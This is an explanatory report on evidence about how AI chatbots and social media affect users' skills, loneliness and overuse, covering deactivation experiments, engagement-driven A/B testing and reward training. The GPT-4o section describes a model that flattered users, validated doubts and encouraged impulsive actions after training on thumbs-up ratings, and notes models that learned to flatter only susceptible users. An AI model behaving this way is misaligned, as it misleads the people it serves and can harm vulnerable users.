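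How well people perform with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 participants). Once the AI was removed, the AI group did not do reliably better than the comparison group, but its members rated their own success higher. An assistant's usage logs contain only the assisted work, so Fan argues for linking them to separate tests of what users can do alone.

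### When AI does harm without being used

These experiments all test for harm from using AI. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a model in which merely having AI available can make someone worse off. The model is based on temptation in the narrower sense, where resisting an available reward is itself unpleasant, rather than on beta.

In each period, a junior researcher chooses between a short project, which gives a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long one, which gives a larger payoff in the next period. The researcher can work alone or hand the project to AI. Using AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but the researcher stays unskilled. A researcher who works alone can become skilled by the next period, after which every project succeeds even without AI.

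The value of a project in the current period is

u = r − α(τ − r)² + d

Here r is the payoff the researcher expects immediately, and d is the expected later payoff after discounting. τ (tau) is the best immediate payoff available, whether or not the researcher takes it, and α (alpha) is the strength of the self-control problem. The self-control penalty grows with the square of the immediate payoff the researcher gives up, so giving up twice as much quadruples the penalty.

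Suppose a successful long project is worth G = 2 after discounting, the chance of success is 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, and alpha is 1. Without AI, the best immediate payoff is 0.4, from the short project. The researcher chooses the long project, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.4² = 0.64. With AI available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. Working alone on the short project now means giving up 0.4, so its value falls to 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.24. Working alone on the long project means giving up all 0.8, so its value falls to 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16.

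| | Short project, alone | Long project, alone | Short project, with AI | Long project, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI not on offer | 0.40 | 0.64 | – | – |
| AI on offer | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A researcher who cares mostly about the present gets 0.96 by handing the long project to AI and stays unskilled, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off". A patient researcher works alone for one period to become skilled, because a skilled researcher gets 1 in every period. If G stays at 2, this happens when the discount factor, delta, is above about 0.95. The patient researcher never uses AI but, because it is available, chooses the short project instead of the long one, which cuts the value of that period from 0.64 to 0.24. The researcher still becomes skilled, so the harm in this simple version lasts one period.

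AI can also leave people who use it worse off. With a delta of 0.92, the researcher uses AI and gets 0.96 in every period. If AI didn't exist, they would get 0.64 once and 1 from then on, a discounted average of about 0.97. They would prefer that path, but they can't follow it once AI is available, because its first period would then be worth only 0.24. Below a delta of about 0.89, having AI makes the researcher better off.

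A stronger self-control problem can make the researcher give up long projects altogether. With an alpha of 1.5, the researcher would still choose the long project if AI didn't exist. With AI, the long project is worth 0.64 and the short one 0.80, so a sufficiently impatient researcher hands the short project to AI instead. Fudenberg and Levine call this "discouragement".

The switch between the two projects done alone depends on squaring the cost of self-control. If that cost rose in proportion to the payoff forgone, AI would lower the value of both projects by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured alpha for AI use, and estimates of beta can't replace it. Two of the students Hamilton and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a "devil on your shoulder", which suggests that resisting it can be unpleasant. The model also assumes that people hand over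 all of the work or none, so it leaves out asking AI for an explanation, which was associated with better learning in several experiments.

### When AI encourages learning

The model can also produce the opposite result. Becoming skilled raises the immediate payoff of short projects to 1, which makes long projects harder to stick to. Someone with a severe self-control problem may therefore prefer to stay unskilled, so that short projects are less tempting.

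Suppose G and alpha are both 5 and the chances of success are the same as before. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 0.4 × 5 − 5 × 0.4² = 1.2 a period from long projects. A skilled one gives in to temptation and does short projects, which yield only 1, so the researcher doesn't learn. Once AI is available, staying unskilled no longer avoids temptation. The best the researcher can get while unskilled is 0.8, from either project with AI, so a patient researcher works without AI and becomes skilled.

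Fudenberg and Levine call this "encouragement". With these chances of success, their sufficient condition for it is that G is above 3.75. The researcher ends up more skilled but worse off, getting 1 a period instead of 1.2. AI would therefore look beneficial on a skills test, although the researcher would have preferred it not to exist.

### Measuring the cost of an unused option

An assistant's logs would show no use by the patient researcher in the first example. A company or researcher looking for overuse would miss such people, and might even use them as the healthy comparison for heavy users. Detecting the harm requires comparing everyone who has access to the assistant, including those who never use it, with people who don't have access.

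Studies can easily lose the comparison between people who have no help available and people who have it but don't use it. To show how people improve without help, Wu and colleagues pool 75 participants who never asked for any. Of these, 42 had no help available and 33 did. If the model is right, those 33 may have found the puzzles more unpleasant, or approached them differently, because help was one click away.

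Researchers could also ask people who never use an assistant what they would pay to have it removed from their work. In the beta-delta model, someone who is sure they won't use it should pay nothing, while in Fudenberg and Levine's model they may pay to avoid the effort of resisting the temptation to use it. The researchers would also have to offer to remove something harmless, because the gym study shows that some people will accept almost any restriction they are offered.

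## Experiments that take the product away

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a product completely for a time, rather than for each hour they cut, as in the phone study. Researchers can then see whether people feel better without the product, what they do instead, and how much they use it afterward.

The researchers usually begin by asking each person for the smallest payment they would accept to stop using the product. To encourage honest answers, they can draw an offer at random and carry it out only if it is at least the amount the person named. People then do best by naming their true figure. Suppose someone needs $40 to give up an app for a month. If they ask for $60 and the offer is $50, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off. If they ask for $30 and the offer is $35, they have to give up the app for $5 less than it is worth to them.

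Researchers then randomly assign who stops using the product and for how long. In some studies the comparison group also stops, but only briefly, so that everyone knows the study is about giving up the product. If the people who stopped for longer still use the product less after they regain access, it may be habit-forming, or they may have learned that they like life without it. Lower use alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

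### Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and valued it less, which suggests that the payments people ask for before deactivating overstate what Facebook is worth to them.

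*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stop using the platform for $25 a week. About a quarter stopped for six weeks and the rest for one. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

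Giving up Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27. Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media found an average effect of 0.11. As with nudges, the larger study found a smaller effect.

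The 2020 experiment also tracked some participants' phones. People who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who gave up Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The mood effects therefore mostly reflect replacing Facebook or Instagram with other apps rather than with time offline.

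Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and people who ignore such invitations may react differently. Randomisation still made a large difference, because when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to the same data, such as comparing heavy and light users, the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Users who wish the product did not exist

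The payment someone requires to stop using a product depends on whether other people are using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. In the first, only the student would stop. In the second, the researchers would already have asked the other participants at the same university to stop in return for money. In the third, all participants at the university, including the student, would stop together.

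| Average answer among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required to stop after others are asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows are consistent. Relative to a world without TikTok, which is valued at zero, u₁ is the value of using TikTok when others use it, and u₀ is the value of not using it when others do. Someone who stops alone goes from u₁ to u₀ and requires $55 to do so, which means u₁ − u₀ = 55. If everyone stops, each user goes from u₁ to zero and would pay $24 for that, so u₁ = −24 and u₀ = −79. The average user loses $24 from TikTok's existence but would lose $79 as the one person without it, so they keep using it. The same calculation for Instagram gives u₁ = −6 and u₀ = −53.

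Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can arise without present bias. A user who knows they are present-biased might pay to remove TikTok from their own phone, but a trapped user would pay only if others lost it too. Among users who wanted TikTok or Instagram gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

The researchers ran the same test on navigation apps, where students placed a positive value on the product even when everyone would lose it. This is a useful check that the phone study lacked. The exact share of trapped users is less certain. In the experiment, 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to stop, but only 33 per cent of users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, according to the team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). For Instagram, 46 per cent would pay for everyone to stop and 57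 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Students also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45 per cent for Instagram.

A similar problem could affect estimates of what chatbots are worth. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025, but the median was $11.40. A minority with very high valuations therefore accounts for most of the total benefit to consumers, which the paper estimates at $172 billion.

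A student graded against classmates who all use AI might want $100 to be the only one who stops, but might gladly stop if the whole class did. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is closer to the navigation case, because their neighbours lose nothing by cooking without it. Asking a class or an office Bursztyn and colleagues' last question would show how much of the $124.50 reflects a fear of falling behind.

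Naivete can inflate these valuations even for someone who uses the product alone. In the late-evening example, a naive user doesn't expect to stay up, so they don't subtract the net loss of 4 from the payment they ask for.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) was an early attempt to take chatbots away from their users. For four days, 11 knowledge workers in South Korea went without language models and could write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model. They wrote 200 entries, or four to five per person a day. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the absence changed.

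Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a randomised experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users in the US between May and July 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. One group of 306 gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 did so for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could have gone undetected, though surveys also asked about violations.

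Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. The gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with each day widened over the two weeks. Emotional state, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

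One explanation is that people asked each other for help. In written answers, 7.7 per cent of the two-week group described asking people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives. Others mentioned having more free time or feeling more present in conversation, although 42.3 per cent said their social lives had changed little or not at all. If time spent with AI directly displaced time with people, heavier users should have gained more from stopping, but reported daily use made no difference. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had built AI more deeply into their routines.

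The evidence for the loneliness result is only moderately strong. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, three times the effect they found. They preregistered loneliness as a separate hypothesis, so they didn't adjust its p-value for the other main outcomes. They also departed from the preregistered statistical model, although other versions gave estimates of similar size.

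The null results are no more certain. The p-value for time spent working implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.20 to +0.11 standard deviations, so working time could have fallen or risen modestly. Working time also doesn't measure output, since someone could work the same hours without AI and finish less.

### Use after access returned

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey. The people who had stopped for longer reported using AI much less than the comparison group. But 326 participants also shared usage records from ChatGPT, and these showed no significant difference between the groups.

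| Measure at follow-up | Source | Difference between groups (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time using AI | Survey | −0.434 | below 0.001 |
| Intensity of use | Survey | −0.276 | 0.001 |
| Time on ChatGPT | Usage records | −0.114 | 0.800 |
| Messages sent to ChatGPT | Usage records | −0.036 | 0.855 |

According to the records, the two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the fortnight after the experiment than in the fortnight before it. But a test of habit formation depends on the difference from the comparison group, because a summer holiday or a new rival product could reduce use in both groups.

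People who have just given up AI for two weeks may feel they should use it less, and may report that they do. The survey and the records also measure different things, so both could be right if, for example, someone returned to ChatGPT but dropped a second assistant.

The usage records don't rule out that ChatGPT is habit-forming, either. The p-value for logged time implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly −1.0 to +0.8 standard deviations, which includes the drop people reported, no change and a large increase. The phone study could detect a lasting drop after its bonus ended because an app recorded the use of everyone in the main sample. A comparable test for chatbots would need complete records from nearly all participants for every assistant they use.

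Loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group at follow-up. If their AI use had really returned to normal, something else must explain the difference. For example, people might have kept up contacts they made during the two weeks, or the follow-up sample might have become unrepresentative.

### Who took part and who dropped out

To join the study, people had to accept $40 a week to give up AI. That is about $174 a month, more than the average valuation in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates, so the offer would have attracted many ordinary users. But it would have put off people whose jobs depend on AI, who are the most likely to work longer hours without it. The null result for working time therefore comes from people who could manage without AI.

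Participants knew which group they were in despite the one-day break. Those who spent two weeks without AI might have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. But a general wish to please the researchers would probably have improved reported mood too, and mood didn't significantly change.

Dropout is a more serious concern. The final survey of the main experiment reached 86 per cent of the two-week group but only 74 per cent of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, the gap was about two percentage points. If the extra 12 per cent missing from the one-day group were half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed, because their social lives had picked up, including them would lower that group's average loneliness by about 0.07 standard deviations. That would remove most of the measured effect of 0.10.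 Zhao and colleagues found similar results after giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but this corrects only for characteristics they had measured.

By the follow-up, 76 per cent of the two-week group and 66 per cent of the one-day group remained, but usage records were available for only 56 and 48 per cent, respectively. People who had gone back to heavy use might have been less willing to share their records, or too busy.

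### The effect of the whole product

Deactivation removes everything a product does at once. Suppose a chatbot's useful answers improve a user's week by 3 points, while its habit of ending every reply with a teasing question makes the week worse by 1 point through lost sleep. Taking the chatbot away would make the week worse by 2 points, so the experiment would show that the user is better off with the chatbot, but not that removing the questions would help.

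An experiment can also find harm that engagement-driven design didn't cause. For example, people might become lonelier because the assistant gives good recipes and they stop asking relatives for them. An assistant never trained for engagement could have the same effect, and a better assistant might have a larger one. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of engagement-driven design, even if the fall in loneliness is real.

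An experiment in which individuals give up AI alone also doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped. A participant who gives up AI alone still has friends who answer their questions by asking ChatGPT. If everyone stopped, friends might be more likely to call each other, and a student without AI would no longer be at a disadvantage to classmates. Bursztyn and colleagues found that a product's estimated value can change from positive to negative when everyone gives it up instead of one person.

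To find out which feature is responsible, researchers have to change one feature while people keep using the product, as in trials that randomly vary how a chatbot behaves.

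## Company tests of engagement features

Companies routinely use randomised A/B tests to vary one feature at a time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, know about such tests. It reports that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 tests a year, and sometimes more than 100,000. Most last two weeks or less.

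### From a metric to a decision

Suppose a chatbot company tests a version that ends each reply with a question. It gives 100,000 users the new version and 100,000 the old one for two weeks. On an average day, 41 per cent of the first group open the app, compared with 40 per cent of the second. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the company will probably release the new version to everyone. If features raise this metric through overuse, choosing features by it leads users to chat more than they planned to, even if nobody at the company decided that they should. After thousands of such tests, the product consists largely of features that did well on the metric.

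Social media companies also use metrics to rank posts. Their software predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or reply to each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in 2020 that gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time instead. Over three months, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Some of the difference may come from other parts of the ranking software, such as filters for low-quality posts.

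Training a chatbot on user feedback applies the same logic to individual replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the usual method, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the company updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. If one of the signals is the thumbs-up button, training pushes the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. The model can learn to end replies with a question without anyone having thought of it, whereas an A/B test can only try a closing question that someone has already thought of.

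### How use can rise while value falls

A company that only wants to make its users happy can still fail, because it sees what they do and has to guess what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this problem with a user who has two sets of preferences, one impulsive (system 1) and one reflective (system 2). If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. In the model, only system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants.

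Let v be the average value of an item to the user's reflective side while that side is still interested, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side makes the user continue to the next item with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user gains v − W from each item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, the reflective side has had enough, but the user continues for as long as the impulsive side stays hooked, an average of p/(1 − p) items. Each of these wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives

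expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, a company could lengthen sessions in two very different ways:

| Version | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An A/B test that counted items would show the same 60 per cent rise for both new versions, although one makes the user much better off and the other much worse off.

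If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to 10 items, and the app is then worth nothing to the user. If p rises further, the user's reflective side foresees a loss and doesn't open the app, so use suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users who go "cold turkey". A naive user, who expected to stop after five items, would keep coming back at a loss, so the company would never see a drop in use to warn it.

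Moreish content isn't always bad, since a post that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens a session from 5 items to 6 and also raises its value from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but their value falls, reaching zero at about 13.6 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to value only until p reaches 0.5. To find that point, the company needs some measure of value besides use.

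### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 about which tweets they wanted to see. A browser extension recorded the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person first. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

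Overall, people rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

Twitter's ranking had a much larger effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Ranking therefore raised the number of tweets people saw by about 60 per cent, but people said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more. This doesn't prove overuse, because people may reasonably read more of a slightly better feed. The survey also asked which tweets people wanted, not how many, so someone could have wanted each tweet and still regretted reading 200 of them.

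Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from leaving out tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Still, giving people what they say they want can mean giving them more of what they already agree with, which is a particular worry with chatbots because they can agree with anyone.

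### Why short tests mislead

Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately gave some users worse results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users worked harder to refine their searches for the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A short test that counted searches could therefore have favoured the worse results, just as counting messages can favour a worse chatbot.

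Facebook ran a similar experiment by removing several quality filters, including those that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, it was less active. YouTube made the opposite change and demoted videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but above the comparison group's after three months.

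Reversals like these are rare. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Sigerson and colleagues' experts also suspected that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting reading. But the Netflix comparison stops at two months, and Facebook's reversal may have taken longer. The experts also said that reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Changes to how a chatbot answers probably belong in that group, because they affect the quality of its content.

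More often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year into a test. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because someone who opens an app once a month will probably not appear in a one-week test.

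### Separating adverts from what users learn about them

Running a test for longer isn't enough to show what users have learned. Suppose Google shows one group three adverts on each results page and another group two. The three-advert group clicks on adverts 13 times per 100 searches at first, and 12 times three months later. These users may have learned to ignore adverts, or a third advert may simply attract fewer clicks at that time of year. Comparing them with the two-advert group wouldn't show which explanation is right, because that group never sees a third advert.

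Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two solutions they used at Google. The first is a "post-period", in which both groups see the same two adverts after the test ends. If the group that used to see three adverts now clicks less than the other, its past experience is the likely explanation, because that is the only systematic difference between the groups.

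The second solution gives results while the test is still running. Each day, Google draws a new random sample of users who normally see two adverts and shows that sample three for that day only. If the sample also clicks 12 times, the drop is seasonal. If it clicks 13 times, the long-exposed group has learned to click less.

Hohnhold and colleagues used these methods in studies that usually lasted about three months, and found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen before. Although a short test would have favoured more adverts, Google then cut the number on mobile searches by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

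A chatbot company could use the same design to study warmth by giving one group a warmer model for three months, then giving everyone the same model and comparing how much each group uses it. It would also have to clear anything the assistant had stored about its users, or the two groups would still get different replies. Even then, higher use in the first group might reflect habit, trust or something useful that people had learned to do, just as in the follow-up to a deactivation experiment.

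Meta tested sending fewer Facebook notifications for a year. According to its data scientists, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use fell at first, slowly recovered, and after a year was higher than in the comparison group. Users were also more satisfied. The data scientists believe that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often on their own. Instagram had been choosing notifications that people were likely to click, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram instead chose notifications that were likely to change what people did, and could then send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

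Long tests bring a company's interests closer to its users' when a bad feature eventually drives people away. They help less when people overuse a product but keep coming back. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user whose session is worth 2 instead of 5 still returns every day, so even after a year-long test, the company would count the version that encourages overuse as a success.

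### Training a companion chatbot on engagement

The company behind the companion app Chai published an early example of training on engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Chai's chatbot used a version of GPT-J with extra training on novels and other literature. GPT-J is a small language model that is very weak by current standards. It wrote four replies to each message, a second model called a reward model scored them, and the user saw the reply with the highest score.

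The reward model learned from millions of past replies on the app. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one. A third predicted whether both would happen. The researchers assigned new users to one of these versions or to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days.

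| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 out of 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent rise means 13 were.

Training for longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, the share of users who come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, some of the extra length may have come from moreish replies that gave people little reason to return. But retention doesn't measure value either, and Irvine and colleagues didn't compare people's actual use with their planned use. Much of the improvement may have come from discarding GPT-J's worst replies, a change users would have welcomed.

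The paper's abstract says that conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and that this raised retention by more than 30 per cent. However, the version with the 30 per cent gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent. Tests of conversation length usually lasted about twelve hours, too short to show whether people would tire of the change. The paper also has unfinished passages, including a result given only as "X%".

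Irvine and colleagues also tested friction, by adding a delay before each reply. One extra second shortened conversations by 3 per cent, and two seconds by 6 per cent. In the goodbye experiments, by contrast, the obstacle was a message, and it led people to write more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

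The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a simpler diagnosis by OpenAI's teams, who found that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

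OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its responses to those of other candidate versions and were more likely to come back daily. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

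The A/B test may have measured users' reactions accurately. A thumbs-up is a judgement about a reply, so it is closer to the ratings in the Twitter study than to a click, but it still rewarded flattery. If a chatbot convinces someone that a bad business idea is brilliant, that person will probably rate the conversation highly. The rating then depends on a belief the chatbot produced, so it can't show whether the advice was good.

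It's also unclear that a longer test would have caught the problem. The most vocal users complained immediately, but others may have enjoyed the flattery and returned for more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also one that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis. But even if it caused all of them, so few cases among hundreds of millions of users would not have changed an average across users. An average would be even less informative about a model that flattered only the most susceptible users, as some models have learned to do in simulated training.

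OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second post, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testing by hand and to let some users try models early. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating.

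OpenAI continued to set usage targets. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but people also returned to the sycophantic version.

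OpenAI seems to have demanded stronger evidence for features that might reduce use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI set the idea aside for months. Yet it had released the April update on the basis of a small A/B test, despite its own testers' doubts.

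### Company records in court

Outsiders usually learn about company tests only when the company publishes them, someone leaks them, or a court makes them public. *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case in Los Angeles, brought some of Meta's internal documents into open court. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. In March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the risks. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, according to Good Morning America.

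Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the woman's lawyers showed the jury documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the company's platforms. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wanted, which outsiders can't infer from usage data. They don't show how much a particular feature increased use, or whether users would have rejected it in advance.

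The verdict doesn't settle those questions either, because the jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent towards one person, whereas an A/B test estimates an average effect across many people. The companies argued that their services can't be blamed for complex mental health problems. Even a perfect A/B test of autoplay or notifications could not show what had caused one woman's illness.

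Records of experiments are more informative than statements of aims. Facebook's test of removing quality filters is known partly from an internal document now in a public archive. The document describes the groups and the size of the early effect, so outsiders can compare that effect with what happened two years later. But lawyers and leakers choose documents that support their case, and a handful of tests may not represent the thousands a company runs each year. For a chatbot, the most useful records would be the reward signals behind each release and the full results of its A/B tests, including those for versions the company rejected. OpenAI's two posts about GPT-4o describe some of this, but give no figures for how much more users liked the sycophantic version or how much more often they came back.

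## Month-long trials of chatbot behaviour

Researchers outside the AI companies can set up a chatbot, vary how it behaves and pay people to talk to it for several weeks, though they can't run A/B tests on ChatGPT's users. Their trials are far smaller than a company's, but researchers can ask participants about things that usage figures don't record, such as loneliness.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows an interest in the user's life.

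### How the researchers set the warmth

To make a model warmer, Kirk and colleagues changed its activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer while processing text. They did not simply instruct it to be friendly, because a user can undo that instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but had almost no effect on models with changed activations.

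They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. From thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, they trained a steering vector, v. This is a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. In the trial, the activations at one middle layer changed from h to

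h + λv

where λ (lambda) was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, higher values make it warmer, and lower values make it colder and more formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. They found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, who agreed to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person had the same λ throughout. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. Another 1,506 people had a single session and took a follow-up survey about a month later.

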